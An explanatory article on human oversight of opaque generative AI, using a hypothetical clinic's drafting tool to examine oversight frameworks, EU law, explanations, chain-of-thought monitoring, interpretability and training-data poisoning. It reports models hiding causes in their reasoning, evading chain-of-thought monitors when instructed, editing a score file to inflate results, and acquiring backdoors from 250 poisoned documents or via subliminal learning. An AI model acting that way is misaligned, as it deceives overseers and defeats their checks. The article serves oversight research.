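# Human oversight of generative AI when its inner workings and training data are hidden

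## What human oversight requires and what is hidden from the overseer

In human oversight of generative AI, people monitor a system that produces text, images, audio or code, and step in when its output could do harm. These overseers may be front-line reviewers, auditors or regulators. They seldom know how the system arrived at a particular output, because nobody can yet fully read its internal computation. They also seldom know what data it was trained on, because most developers keep that secret. Researchers call this condition opacity. It can arise because someone conceals a system's workings or origins, because they are too technical for the overseer, or because nobody yet understands them.

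To make a generative model, a developer starts with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, the developer runs very large amounts of text through the network, often trillions of words, and has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. No engineer writes or chooses the resulting rules. People then rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer uses this feedback to train the model further towards the kind of answers people prefer. Training data, in the broad sense, means all the material used to set the parameters, including this feedback and any text written by other models. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible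 next token. The software draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. Many products also connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a database or an email account, so its output can trigger actions.

The provider is the company that develops and supplies the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work. Most human oversight happens at the deployer, although the provider has most of the knowledge about the model.

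### Monitoring and intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because the activity must be deliberate, reducing risk by luck does not count, and an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them. Under this definition, oversight is effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, a test that many real arrangements might fail. Having a person at the end of the process does not by itself show that oversight is effective.

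On this account, monitoring is a search for cues. The overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Intervention means correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case, or having someone retrain or redesign the system. It depends on the overseer's authority and skill to act, and on whether a workable action exists at that moment. Opacity first causes problems at the start of monitoring, because cues that would have revealed a bad output may not reach the overseer.

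In a hypothetical clinic, patients send messages through an online portal, and a language model drafts a reply to each one using extracts from the patient's record. The model is closed, meaning that its provider sells access to it but keeps its parameters and training data private. A nurse reads each draft alongside the full record, then sends, edits or discards it. A patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether she can use ibuprofen for her back. The model drafts a reply saying she can, although the combination raises her risk of bleeding.

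Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight usually needs at least three layers, and the clinic has a use for all of them:

- In real-time oversight, people halt, change or override single outputs before they do harm. The nurse who catches the ibuprofen draft works here.
- Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and changes the model, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. A manager who sees that drafts about painkillers need correction every week could bar the tool from medication questions.
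- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer might use patients' complaints to demand a fix from the provider.

One person can hold several of these roles. In their radiology example, the radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool also overrides its errors and reports patterns of error to others. With a closed model, though, the systemic layer is split between the clinic, which can see the pattern of mistakes, and the provider, which alone can retrain the model.

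The same paper distinguishes three grades of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, as when the tool returns no draft and the nurse writes the reply herself. In *error detection*, the nurse has to recognise a bad draft that looks finished. In *synergy*, she must also leave good drafts alone, so that she and the model together do better than either would alone. The overseer needs to know more about the model at each grade. For a handover, it may be enough that the system visibly stops. Synergy requires a fairly accurate sense of when the model is reliable, and an opaque model gives few direct signs of that.

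### The four conditions and the one that opacity attacks

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. They derive these conditions from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. How much power the overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider. The nurse is in much the same position as the overseer of the applications tool.

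*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, which risks are present, what she could do about them and what would follow. *Self-control* means that she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. A reviewer who cares only about clearing the queue lacks fitting intentions, even if she could spot every error.

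The authors argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a reviewer who could not have known enough to catch a mistake is not morally responsible for missing it. Organisations may still blame the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues warn that blame for a failure can shift from designers and employers to the individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat. People in the role seem to feel the difference between being responsible and being blamed. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

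Opacity directly reduces epistemic access. If nobody can tell the nurse what in the message or the record led the model to its answer, she loses one way of knowing whether the answer is sound. Opacity affects causal power more narrowly. The nurse keeps her power to discard any draft, because she can do so without understanding it. But it is harder to choose an intervention that will prevent the next error when the cause is unknown, and the clinic can't make the most thorough interventions (changing the training data, retraining) itself.

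Hiding a model's inner workings and training data harms the overseer's self-control and fitting intentions only indirectly, if at all. Accountability requirements could plausibly contribute to this harm. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let a doubtful output stand if they believe they could not justify the override. A model that gives no reliable reasons for its advice probably makes that justification harder to write. Frustration may also contribute, and there is some direct evidence for it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people with a background in computer science or psychology checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check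 every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for, among other things, insight into the system's capabilities and how it makes decisions.

The participants made that request even though they had a sample solution and could judge any single grade without knowing anything about the model. They lacked a way to decide which grades to check first. The workshops were small and the task was artificial, so they provide little evidence about how often reviewers miss errors, but they do suggest that opacity leaves reviewers unable to decide how to divide their attention.

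Oversight does not require full transparency. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer needs only enough knowledge to achieve the relevant objectives. Their table of sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight supports this. Fourteen affect epistemic access, and only a few of those fourteen concern how understandable the system is. The others include training, domain expertise, exhaustion, time pressure and automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it). A nurse who knows her pharmacology and has two minutes for each draft may have better epistemic access to the ibuprofen error than an engineer who can inspect the model's parameters.

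The weak spot of the account is the word "sufficient", which is deliberately vague because different settings demand different levels of knowledge. The account does not specify how much is enough in any given setting, and for opaque systems that is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks outputs can be checked well enough from outside will say that the nurse's knowledge suffices, while someone who worries about errors that look right even to an expert will disagree.

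### Kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the standard account, the sociologist Jenna Burrell separates three sources of opacity in machine learning. First, companies and institutions conceal their systems to protect a trade advantage or to stop people from gaming them. Second, most people lack the specialist skill needed to read code and models. Third, the scale and complexity of machine learning create a mismatch between the mathematics and the way people reason, so even a specialist with full access cannot give a satisfying account of why the system decided as it did. Burrell's examples, which included a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits, were modest by present standards, and the problem is far worse in a model with billions of parameters.

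Secrecy and complexity are easy to confuse in a commercial chatbot because both keep the customer from understanding how it works. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, show the difference. Publishing the parameters ends the secrecy about them but leaves the computation just as hard to follow. An overseer who obtained a closed model's parameters by court order would still lack an explanation of them.

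The provider, by contrast, knows at least in part what the training data are, because it collected or bought them, filtered them, and paid people to produce some of them. Nobody has read all of the trillions of words, and records of where a given text came from may be poor. But the provider can search the data, count what is there and answer questions about them, which an outsider cannot do. The clinic can't learn whether the model trained on outdated drug leaflets mostly because the provider has chosen not to disclose this. The provider may cite competition, copyright disputes or the privacy of people who appear in the data.

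Each problem needs a different remedy. A law, a contract or a regulator's demand can overcome secrecy, and can do so immediately. The clinic can make up for missing expertise by training its staff or hiring someone with the skill. No law can make a provider disclose an understanding it does not have, so the unreadable inner workings require research and, until that research succeeds, forms of oversight that do not depend on it. A rule that orders providers to "explain the model" confuses these cases. It may produce a document, but that document can contain only what the provider knows.

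### Who can see what in the clinic

Auditors and researchers describe overseers by the kind of access they have to a model. An overseer with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an output. Neither term covers the training data, which an auditor has to request separately.

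| | Can see | Cannot see | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing nurse | The patient's message, the full record, the draft | Why the model wrote the draft; how often similar drafts go wrong elsewhere | Send, edit, discard, report |
| Clinic managers | Drafts and corrections in bulk, complaints, the contract, the provider's instructions for use | Parameters, internal activity, training data | Restrict the tool's uses, change the workflow, switch it off |
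| Outside auditor | Outputs for any test messages the auditor chooses; documents that the clinic or provider hands over | Parameters and internal activity, unless the provider grants white-box access; most of the training data | Test, compare, publish or report findings |
| Provider | Parameters, internal activity, its own records of the training data | What most of the internal activity means; what became of the patient | Retrain, filter, update or withdraw the model |

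The provider's row shows that the clinic is also partly hidden from the provider. Whether the patient bled is recorded in a medical record that the provider should not read, and the clinic's duty of confidentiality may keep even the original message from the provider's safety staff. Gaube and colleagues note in passing that overseeing people's conversations with AI in healthcare can threaten privacy. Legitimate privacy protections may therefore prevent the provider, which could correct the model, from learning that it needs correcting.

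Suppose the nurse catches the ibuprofen draft and reports it. For that patient, oversight has worked without anyone examining the model's inner workings. Finding the cause is harder. Perhaps the software left the medication list out of the extracts it sent, which the managers could discover from their own logs. Perhaps the training text is full of general advice on back pain that recommends ibuprofen to everyone, which only the provider could investigate. The people who rated answers during training may have preferred short, reassuring replies to ones with warnings. Or the model may have left out the warning by chance, when nineteen drafts in twenty would have included it; an auditor with black-box access could find that out by sending the same message many times. Each cause calls for a different repair by a different party. Opacity therefore tends to hinder the systemic layer more than the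 real-time layer, because people can often stop an error they cannot explain but will have trouble predicting where it will turn up next.

### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, as Sterz and colleagues summarise it, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains how the Act divides responsibility between provider and deployer. The provider decides on suitable measures and either builds them into the system or sets them out in the instructions for use for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer assigns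 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and supports them. The overseer must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output.

Of the four conditions, causal power corresponds roughly to authority, and part of epistemic access to competence and training. Lauber-Rönsberg observes that the Act specifies little about technical design. Article 14 gives the deployer no right to inspect parameters or training data. Separate disclosure laws govern what providers must reveal about their data.

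These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them by amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Omnibus also softened a duty related to missing expertise. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, and now they have to take measures to support that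 literacy.

It is uncertain whether the clinic's tool would count as high-risk. The Omnibus narrows what counts as a "safety component" and excludes systems that only assist users or improve efficiency, which is how a provider would probably describe a drafting tool. Lauber-Rönsberg mentions another exception, for systems that perform only a "preparatory task", and lists its interpretation among the open questions. A draft that a nurse must approve seems formally preparatory, but it is unclear whether it still is if she approves nearly every draft unread.

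Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, protects people against decisions that software makes about them on its own, for instance by profiling them, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Most of the clinic's replies would not reach the threshold for Article 22, though a message that refused someone treatment might. Whether the article applied would then depend on the nurse's review, because it covers only decisions made without real human involvement. European data protection authorities said in guidelines of 2018 that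 a token gesture does not count as real involvement.

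## What explanations, written reasoning and interpretability show of the inner workings

A nurse who wants to correct a draft, or a patient who wants to contest a decision, needs some idea of why the system produced it. Nobody can fully read the model's computation, so overseers rely on partial evidence. They can ask for an explanation afterwards, read the reasoning that some models write before answering, or, with enough access, measure the model's internal activity.

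### Explanations after the fact

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model. The nurse types "Why did you tell her ibuprofen was fine?", and the software sends her question and the draft back through the model. The resulting explanation may be that short courses of ibuprofen are safe for most people with back pain. But the model generates this explanation as it generates all text, one probable token after another, and nothing ensures that it matches the computation that produced the draft.

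Researchers therefore distinguish faithful explanations, which name what caused the output, from plausible ones, which convince the reader whether or not they are true. If the software had left the medication list out of the extracts it sent, the faithful explanation of the ibuprofen draft would be that the input mentioned no blood thinner. The paragraph about short courses would be plausible but wouldn't give the cause, and a nurse who accepted it wouldn't look for the missing list. Training probably favours plausibility, because the people who rate a model's answers can tell whether an explanation sounds right but can't observe the cause. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses "Epistemia" for the wider condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and readers feel they know something they have never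 judged.

To measure whether an explanation is faithful, an experimenter has to know the true cause, and usually plants one. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted fragments into a model's reasoning that told it to leave out something the answer would normally include, such as Einstein's name. Some fragments justified this with hatred of humans, and others with a milder reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted the name. The researchers then tested whether the model would disclose the reason for the omission. The inserted reasoning shaped the answers, but the models generally did not disclose it. The set-up is artificial, but it shows that an explanation can omit a cause written in plain text a few lines earlier.

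Feature-attribution tools score how much each part of an input contributed to the output, without relying on the model's own account. Some calculate the scores from the model's parameters, which requires white-box access. Others remove one part of the input at a time and record how the output changes, which anyone who can send inputs to the model can do. The clinic's managers could run the patient's message twenty times with the line that lists the blood thinner and twenty times without it, then count the drafts in each set that warn about bleeding. If the counts are about the same, the line probably had little influence on the warnings.

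This works best when a model returns a single number or label. With generated text, someone must first decide which feature of the draft to measure. Parts of the input also interact. If the record mentions the blood thinner twice, deleting one mention may not change the draft, although deleting both would. A high score for a line shows that the line affected the draft, but not how the model used it.

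Even a faithful explanation does no good unless it changes what the reviewer does. The usual worry is that reviewers rely too much on the AI and accept wrong outputs they could have caught. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under specific conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided and when people have a real incentive to scrutinise the output. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford had tested this in 2023 by having participants find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested answer quick to check.

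The maze result may carry over only in part, because a medical message, unlike a maze, often has no visible right answer. It does suggest that an explanation that takes seconds to check would suit a nurse with two minutes for each draft, such as an excerpt from the medication list next to the claim it supports. Checking a paragraph of pharmacology takes about as long as answering the patient's question, and Spatola warns that people may still defer to the system when an explanation is too hard to verify in real time. A fluent but wrong paragraph could strengthen automation bias.

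### Written reasoning before the answer

Many current models write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that can run to several pages, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so this text can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. The written reasoning may be incomplete, because a good deal of computation happens inside the network between one token and the next. The provider can read the full text, but customers of closed models often get only a summary or nothing.

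To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular option, often a wrong one. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then count how often the written reasoning cites the hint as a reason for the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a small black square as one such hint. The prompt began with easy examples that had a square beside every correct option, then put a square beside one option of the real question. The written reasoning cited the square 3% of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. For the reasoning models, the rate was 17% for Qwen, 25% for DeepSeek and 35% for Gemini.

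Later in 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time, according to the summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). Those models are now old, and newer measurements tend to look better, but the figures are hard to compare. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall acknowledgment rate of 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the reasoning, and 82.6% when a pipeline of keyword patterns and another model judged it. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on sycophancy hints, which tempt a model to agree with somebody's stated view. The ranking of the tested models stayed stable under both methods, so comparisons within one study are safer than any absolute percentage.

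What an overseer can detect also depends on which text they see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* compares open-weight models' reasoning with their answers to the user and reports that only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases, while only the answer did so in almost none. An overseer who sees only the answer, such as a nurse reading a finished draft, would miss the acknowledgements that appear only in the reasoning.

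Chance further complicates the count. Suppose a model picks option C in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. Roughly 40 of those 60 answers are due to the hint, but nobody can tell which 40, so reasoning that omits the hint is not always unfaithful. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) addresses this by scoring probabilities instead of single answers. The paper also sets a less demanding standard than full faithfulness, since written reasoning cannot and should not reflect every detail of a computation. Under this standard, which researchers call monitorability, a reader must be able to tell from the text that a given factor was among the key influences on the answer.

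The title of that paper refers to a common defence of monitoring. According to this defence, a model can answer an easy question without writing anything down but must write out its reasoning on a hard task, which makes the important steps visible. The researchers therefore built a score that covers only cases in which the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, and they found failures there too. This could happen if a model needs to write out its arithmetic but leaves out the consideration that decided the result. The defence still has some force for tasks in which the dangerous part is also the hard part.

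The most detailed recent measurements of a leading model come from its provider. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measured this. A second model, the monitor, reviews a record of Astra's work on a task and answers a question about it. The question may be whether a planted change influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to reach a solution, or whether the output has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task. The testers vary what the monitor can see: only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

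In its basic form, the score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. But Astra scored below its predecessor at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it writes shorter reasoning that often omits the evidence a monitor needs, and more often writes none. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer.

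The gap did not close everywhere. In a set of health queries that OpenAI labels "Patient Opinion", a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought, even when long, gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Oddly, Astra's final answers in the same test mentioned the planted change more often than its predecessor's did. This test is closer than the black square test to the daily work of a clinic whose patients often write what they hope to hear.

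OpenAI also found that a model can sometimes evade chain-of-thought monitoring when testers instruct it to. The company says it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is safe. It also concedes in its overview that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

How much written reasoning can show in future depends partly on how models are designed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run internal activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, which could lead competitors to build models whose reasoning people cannot read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project,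 urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

### Concepts in the internal activity

Interpretability research starts from the long list of numbers that a language model holds at each token position. The model's layers update this list in turn, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

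*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a method of finding such directions, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activity there would change the activity in the final layer, at the same token position and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts. The averaging removes what is peculiar to any one sentence and leaves the model's general disposition to produce a given word. In symbols:

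J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the activity at the chosen layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer. W is the model's own table for turning activity into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of words that the model is, in effect, ready to produce, even if it never does.

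A word on the list could be a by-product that plays no part in the answer, so the researchers test this by changing it. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears on the list in the middle layers although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the activity alone, the answer became 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated middle step like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap also took effect earlier in the network than directly swapping the answers did, which is evidence that the spider direction does not simply contain the number 8.

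A broader test gave weaker results. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words across sixteen kinds of question. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers differently, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

The directions that the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, but their effect on behaviour differs greatly from task to task. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active ones, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, while its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, which supports the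 idea that written reasoning can do some of the work otherwise done internally. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" internally. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

The lens is useful for oversight because it can pick up things the output leaves out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, in which the model edited a score file to make a system's results look better. "Manipulation" was active as the model wrote the false values. In another example, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to know the danger, and "WARNING" and "dangerous" were active while the model was still reading the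 message.

These cases were selected, so they give little evidence of how often the lens would miss something. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with it is sufficient. A harmful habit that training has made automatic might bypass these directions, as the Spanish prose did. The lens can only identify concepts that have a single-token name, and some of its lists make no sense to anyone. It also doesn't show how the words in a list relate, so a list with "ibuprofen", "bleeding" and "safe" on it would not show whether the model had recognised the danger or dismissed it.

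Other methods have different trade-offs. A probe, a small classifier trained on internal activity, needs little compute, but it looks for only one concept that a researcher chose in advance, and it may find information that the model contains but doesn't use. Methods that generate a free-text description of the activity can express whole relationships, but they need more compute and are more likely to make things up. All of these methods need white-box access. Anyone with the skill and hardware can try them on open-weight models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside article on the lens, reproduces a small example on an open model. For a closed model, the clinic and its auditor depend on the provider.

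### The case for models that people can understand

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that trying to explain opaque models is a mistake when the stakes are high. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, and the user does not know which. She recommended that developers build inherently interpretable models, such as a short list of rules or a points table, whose whole computation a person can follow.

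Rudin argued that, contrary to the standard objection, interpretable models are often no less accurate than opaque ones on structured data with meaningful categories. In her best-known example, from American criminal justice, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool. She proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well.

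That condition matters for generative AI because no inherently interpretable model matches the leading generative systems at reading a patient's free-form message and writing a suitable reply. A strict requirement for interpretability would therefore amount to a ban on the tool, which some clinics might reasonably choose. But deciding whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner is a separate task from writing the reply. That decision depends on a few structured facts, and a table of drug interactions handles it in a form that any nurse can inspect. Rudin's argument still counts against letting a language model make that decision just because it is writing the reply.

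### A legal right to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but it does not require interpretable models. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and cited trade secrecy as its reason for not saying more. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

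The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to how her data was processed. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

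The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as the Austrian law did.

The ruling applies only to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so it would matter to the clinic only if, for example, a patient were refused treatment without real human review. The clinic would then struggle to comply, because the provider of a language model has no statement of principles comparable to the formula a credit-scoring company can show a judge. The clinic could at least rerun the request with altered details and report what changed the outcome, which is close to what the judges suggested and needs no access to the parameters.

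### What the reviewing nurse gains

An explanation helps the nurse most when it points her to something she can check. If a draft quotes the line of the record it relies on, she can confirm that line or notice that no medication line is there. A justification in the model's own words may remind her of something she overlooked, but she should not treat it as evidence of why the model produced that draft.

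If the provider shows the reviewer the chain of thought, she can find the fault in seconds when it contains the sentence "the record lists no current medication". But if it doesn't mention medication, she can't tell from it whether medication affected the draft. With several pages to read for each message, she would soon stop reading, so the managers will probably get more from it when they investigate a run of similar errors.

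She has no interpretability output to read when she reviews a draft. The provider could run a lens over every message and flag any draft that carries no warning even though "dangerous" was active inside the model. Such flags might well lead her to read more closely drafts she would otherwise skim. But she could not treat an unflagged draft as safe. Ibuprofen for back pain is such common advice that the model may produce it automatically, with no internal sign of danger for the lens to detect.

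## Secret training data and what disclosure rules reveal

Advice to take ibuprofen for back pain may well be so common in the training text that the model repeats it automatically, but the clinic can't confirm this because only the provider can search that text. An overseer who can't look at the data has trouble judging which patients and subjects the model handles badly, how old its medical knowledge is, and whether someone has planted a behaviour in the model.

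Language models tend to do worse on subjects that appear rarely in their training text. So the clinic's managers would like to know how much of the medical text concerns children, pregnancy or kidney disease, and how much is in the languages their patients write in. They can test the tool on each kind of message without seeing the training data. But they have to guess which kinds to test first, and they may never think of an unusual combination, such as a kidney patient who writes in Tagalog.

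Many providers state a cut-off date, after which they added no text, but this date doesn't show how old the rest of the text is. Suppose a regulator added a bleeding warning to a drug's label one year before the cut-off. The training data might then contain fifteen years of articles without the warning and one year of articles with it, so the model could easily reproduce the older advice. The managers would see the problem if they had a count of documents by year.

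Such counts would not be enough to predict how the model behaves. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a developer can give extra weight to scarce material during training, so representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. Knowing what is in the data mainly helps an overseer decide what to test.

### Behaviour that enters through the data

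Providers collect much of their training text from the open web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, someone publishes text to give a future model a hidden behaviour. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence against what researchers had often assumed, that a poisoner would need to control a certain share of the training data. If that were true, the size of large models' datasets would protect them.

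Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to implant a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not implant it reliably, but 250 did at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. For the largest models, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the tokens.

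It is uncertain how far this applies to a commercial product. The leading models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, giving slightly worse advice about one brand of drug. Later training might also weaken a planted behaviour. Still, someone reading samples from hundreds of billions of tokens is unlikely to find the 250 planted documents, and a tester would probably miss the behaviour unless a test message happened to contain the phrase. The provider could know as little about it as the clinic does, and then a rule requiring the provider to disclose what it knows wouldn't help.

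A model can also pick up a behaviour from training text that looks innocent. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

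In a more worrying version, the teacher had learned to write insecure computer code and, as a side effect, gave malicious answers on other subjects. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists, but nearly 10% of the student's answers to open-ended questions were still harmful, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the lists contain no coded message about owls that any reader could learn to decode. Cloud and colleagues prove a result for a simplified case that helps to explain why. Both models start from the same parameters. Training moves the teacher's parameters by a small step Δ_T, which changes its output on any input by about J·Δ_T, where J records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The student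 then takes one small step Δ_S towards copying the changed outputs. If the training penalises squared differences, Δ_S is proportional to Jᵀ·J·Δ_T, and therefore:

Δ_S · Δ_T ∝ |J · Δ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. The proof doesn't cover the experiments, which used many steps and filtered text, but it helps explain the result with the numbers.

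Many providers now train on text that other models wrote, including earlier versions of their own models. Such text can pass on traits of the model that wrote it, yet an overseer could read every line and find nothing wrong. Cloud and colleagues failed to detect these traits even when they had another model examine the data. To assess the risk, an overseer would need to know which model wrote the text and how that model behaved.

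### Models with searchable training data

A few developers publish their models' parameters, code and training data. One is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle that makes the OLMo models. In April 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool that links passages in a model's answer to training documents that contain them word for word. The tool finds the longest matching passages and keeps the most distinctive ones. It then retrieves documents that contain them and ranks these by relevance to the conversation. Because Ai2 had indexed the data in advance, searching about 4.6 trillion tokens took seconds.

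If the clinic's draft came from such a model, a manager could select the sentence about ibuprofen and perhaps find several general health articles with the same wording, none of which mentioned blood thinners. That would make it more likely that the draft lacked the warning because the model had followed generic advice, and the managers could stop using the tool for advice about painkillers until somebody fixed the problem.

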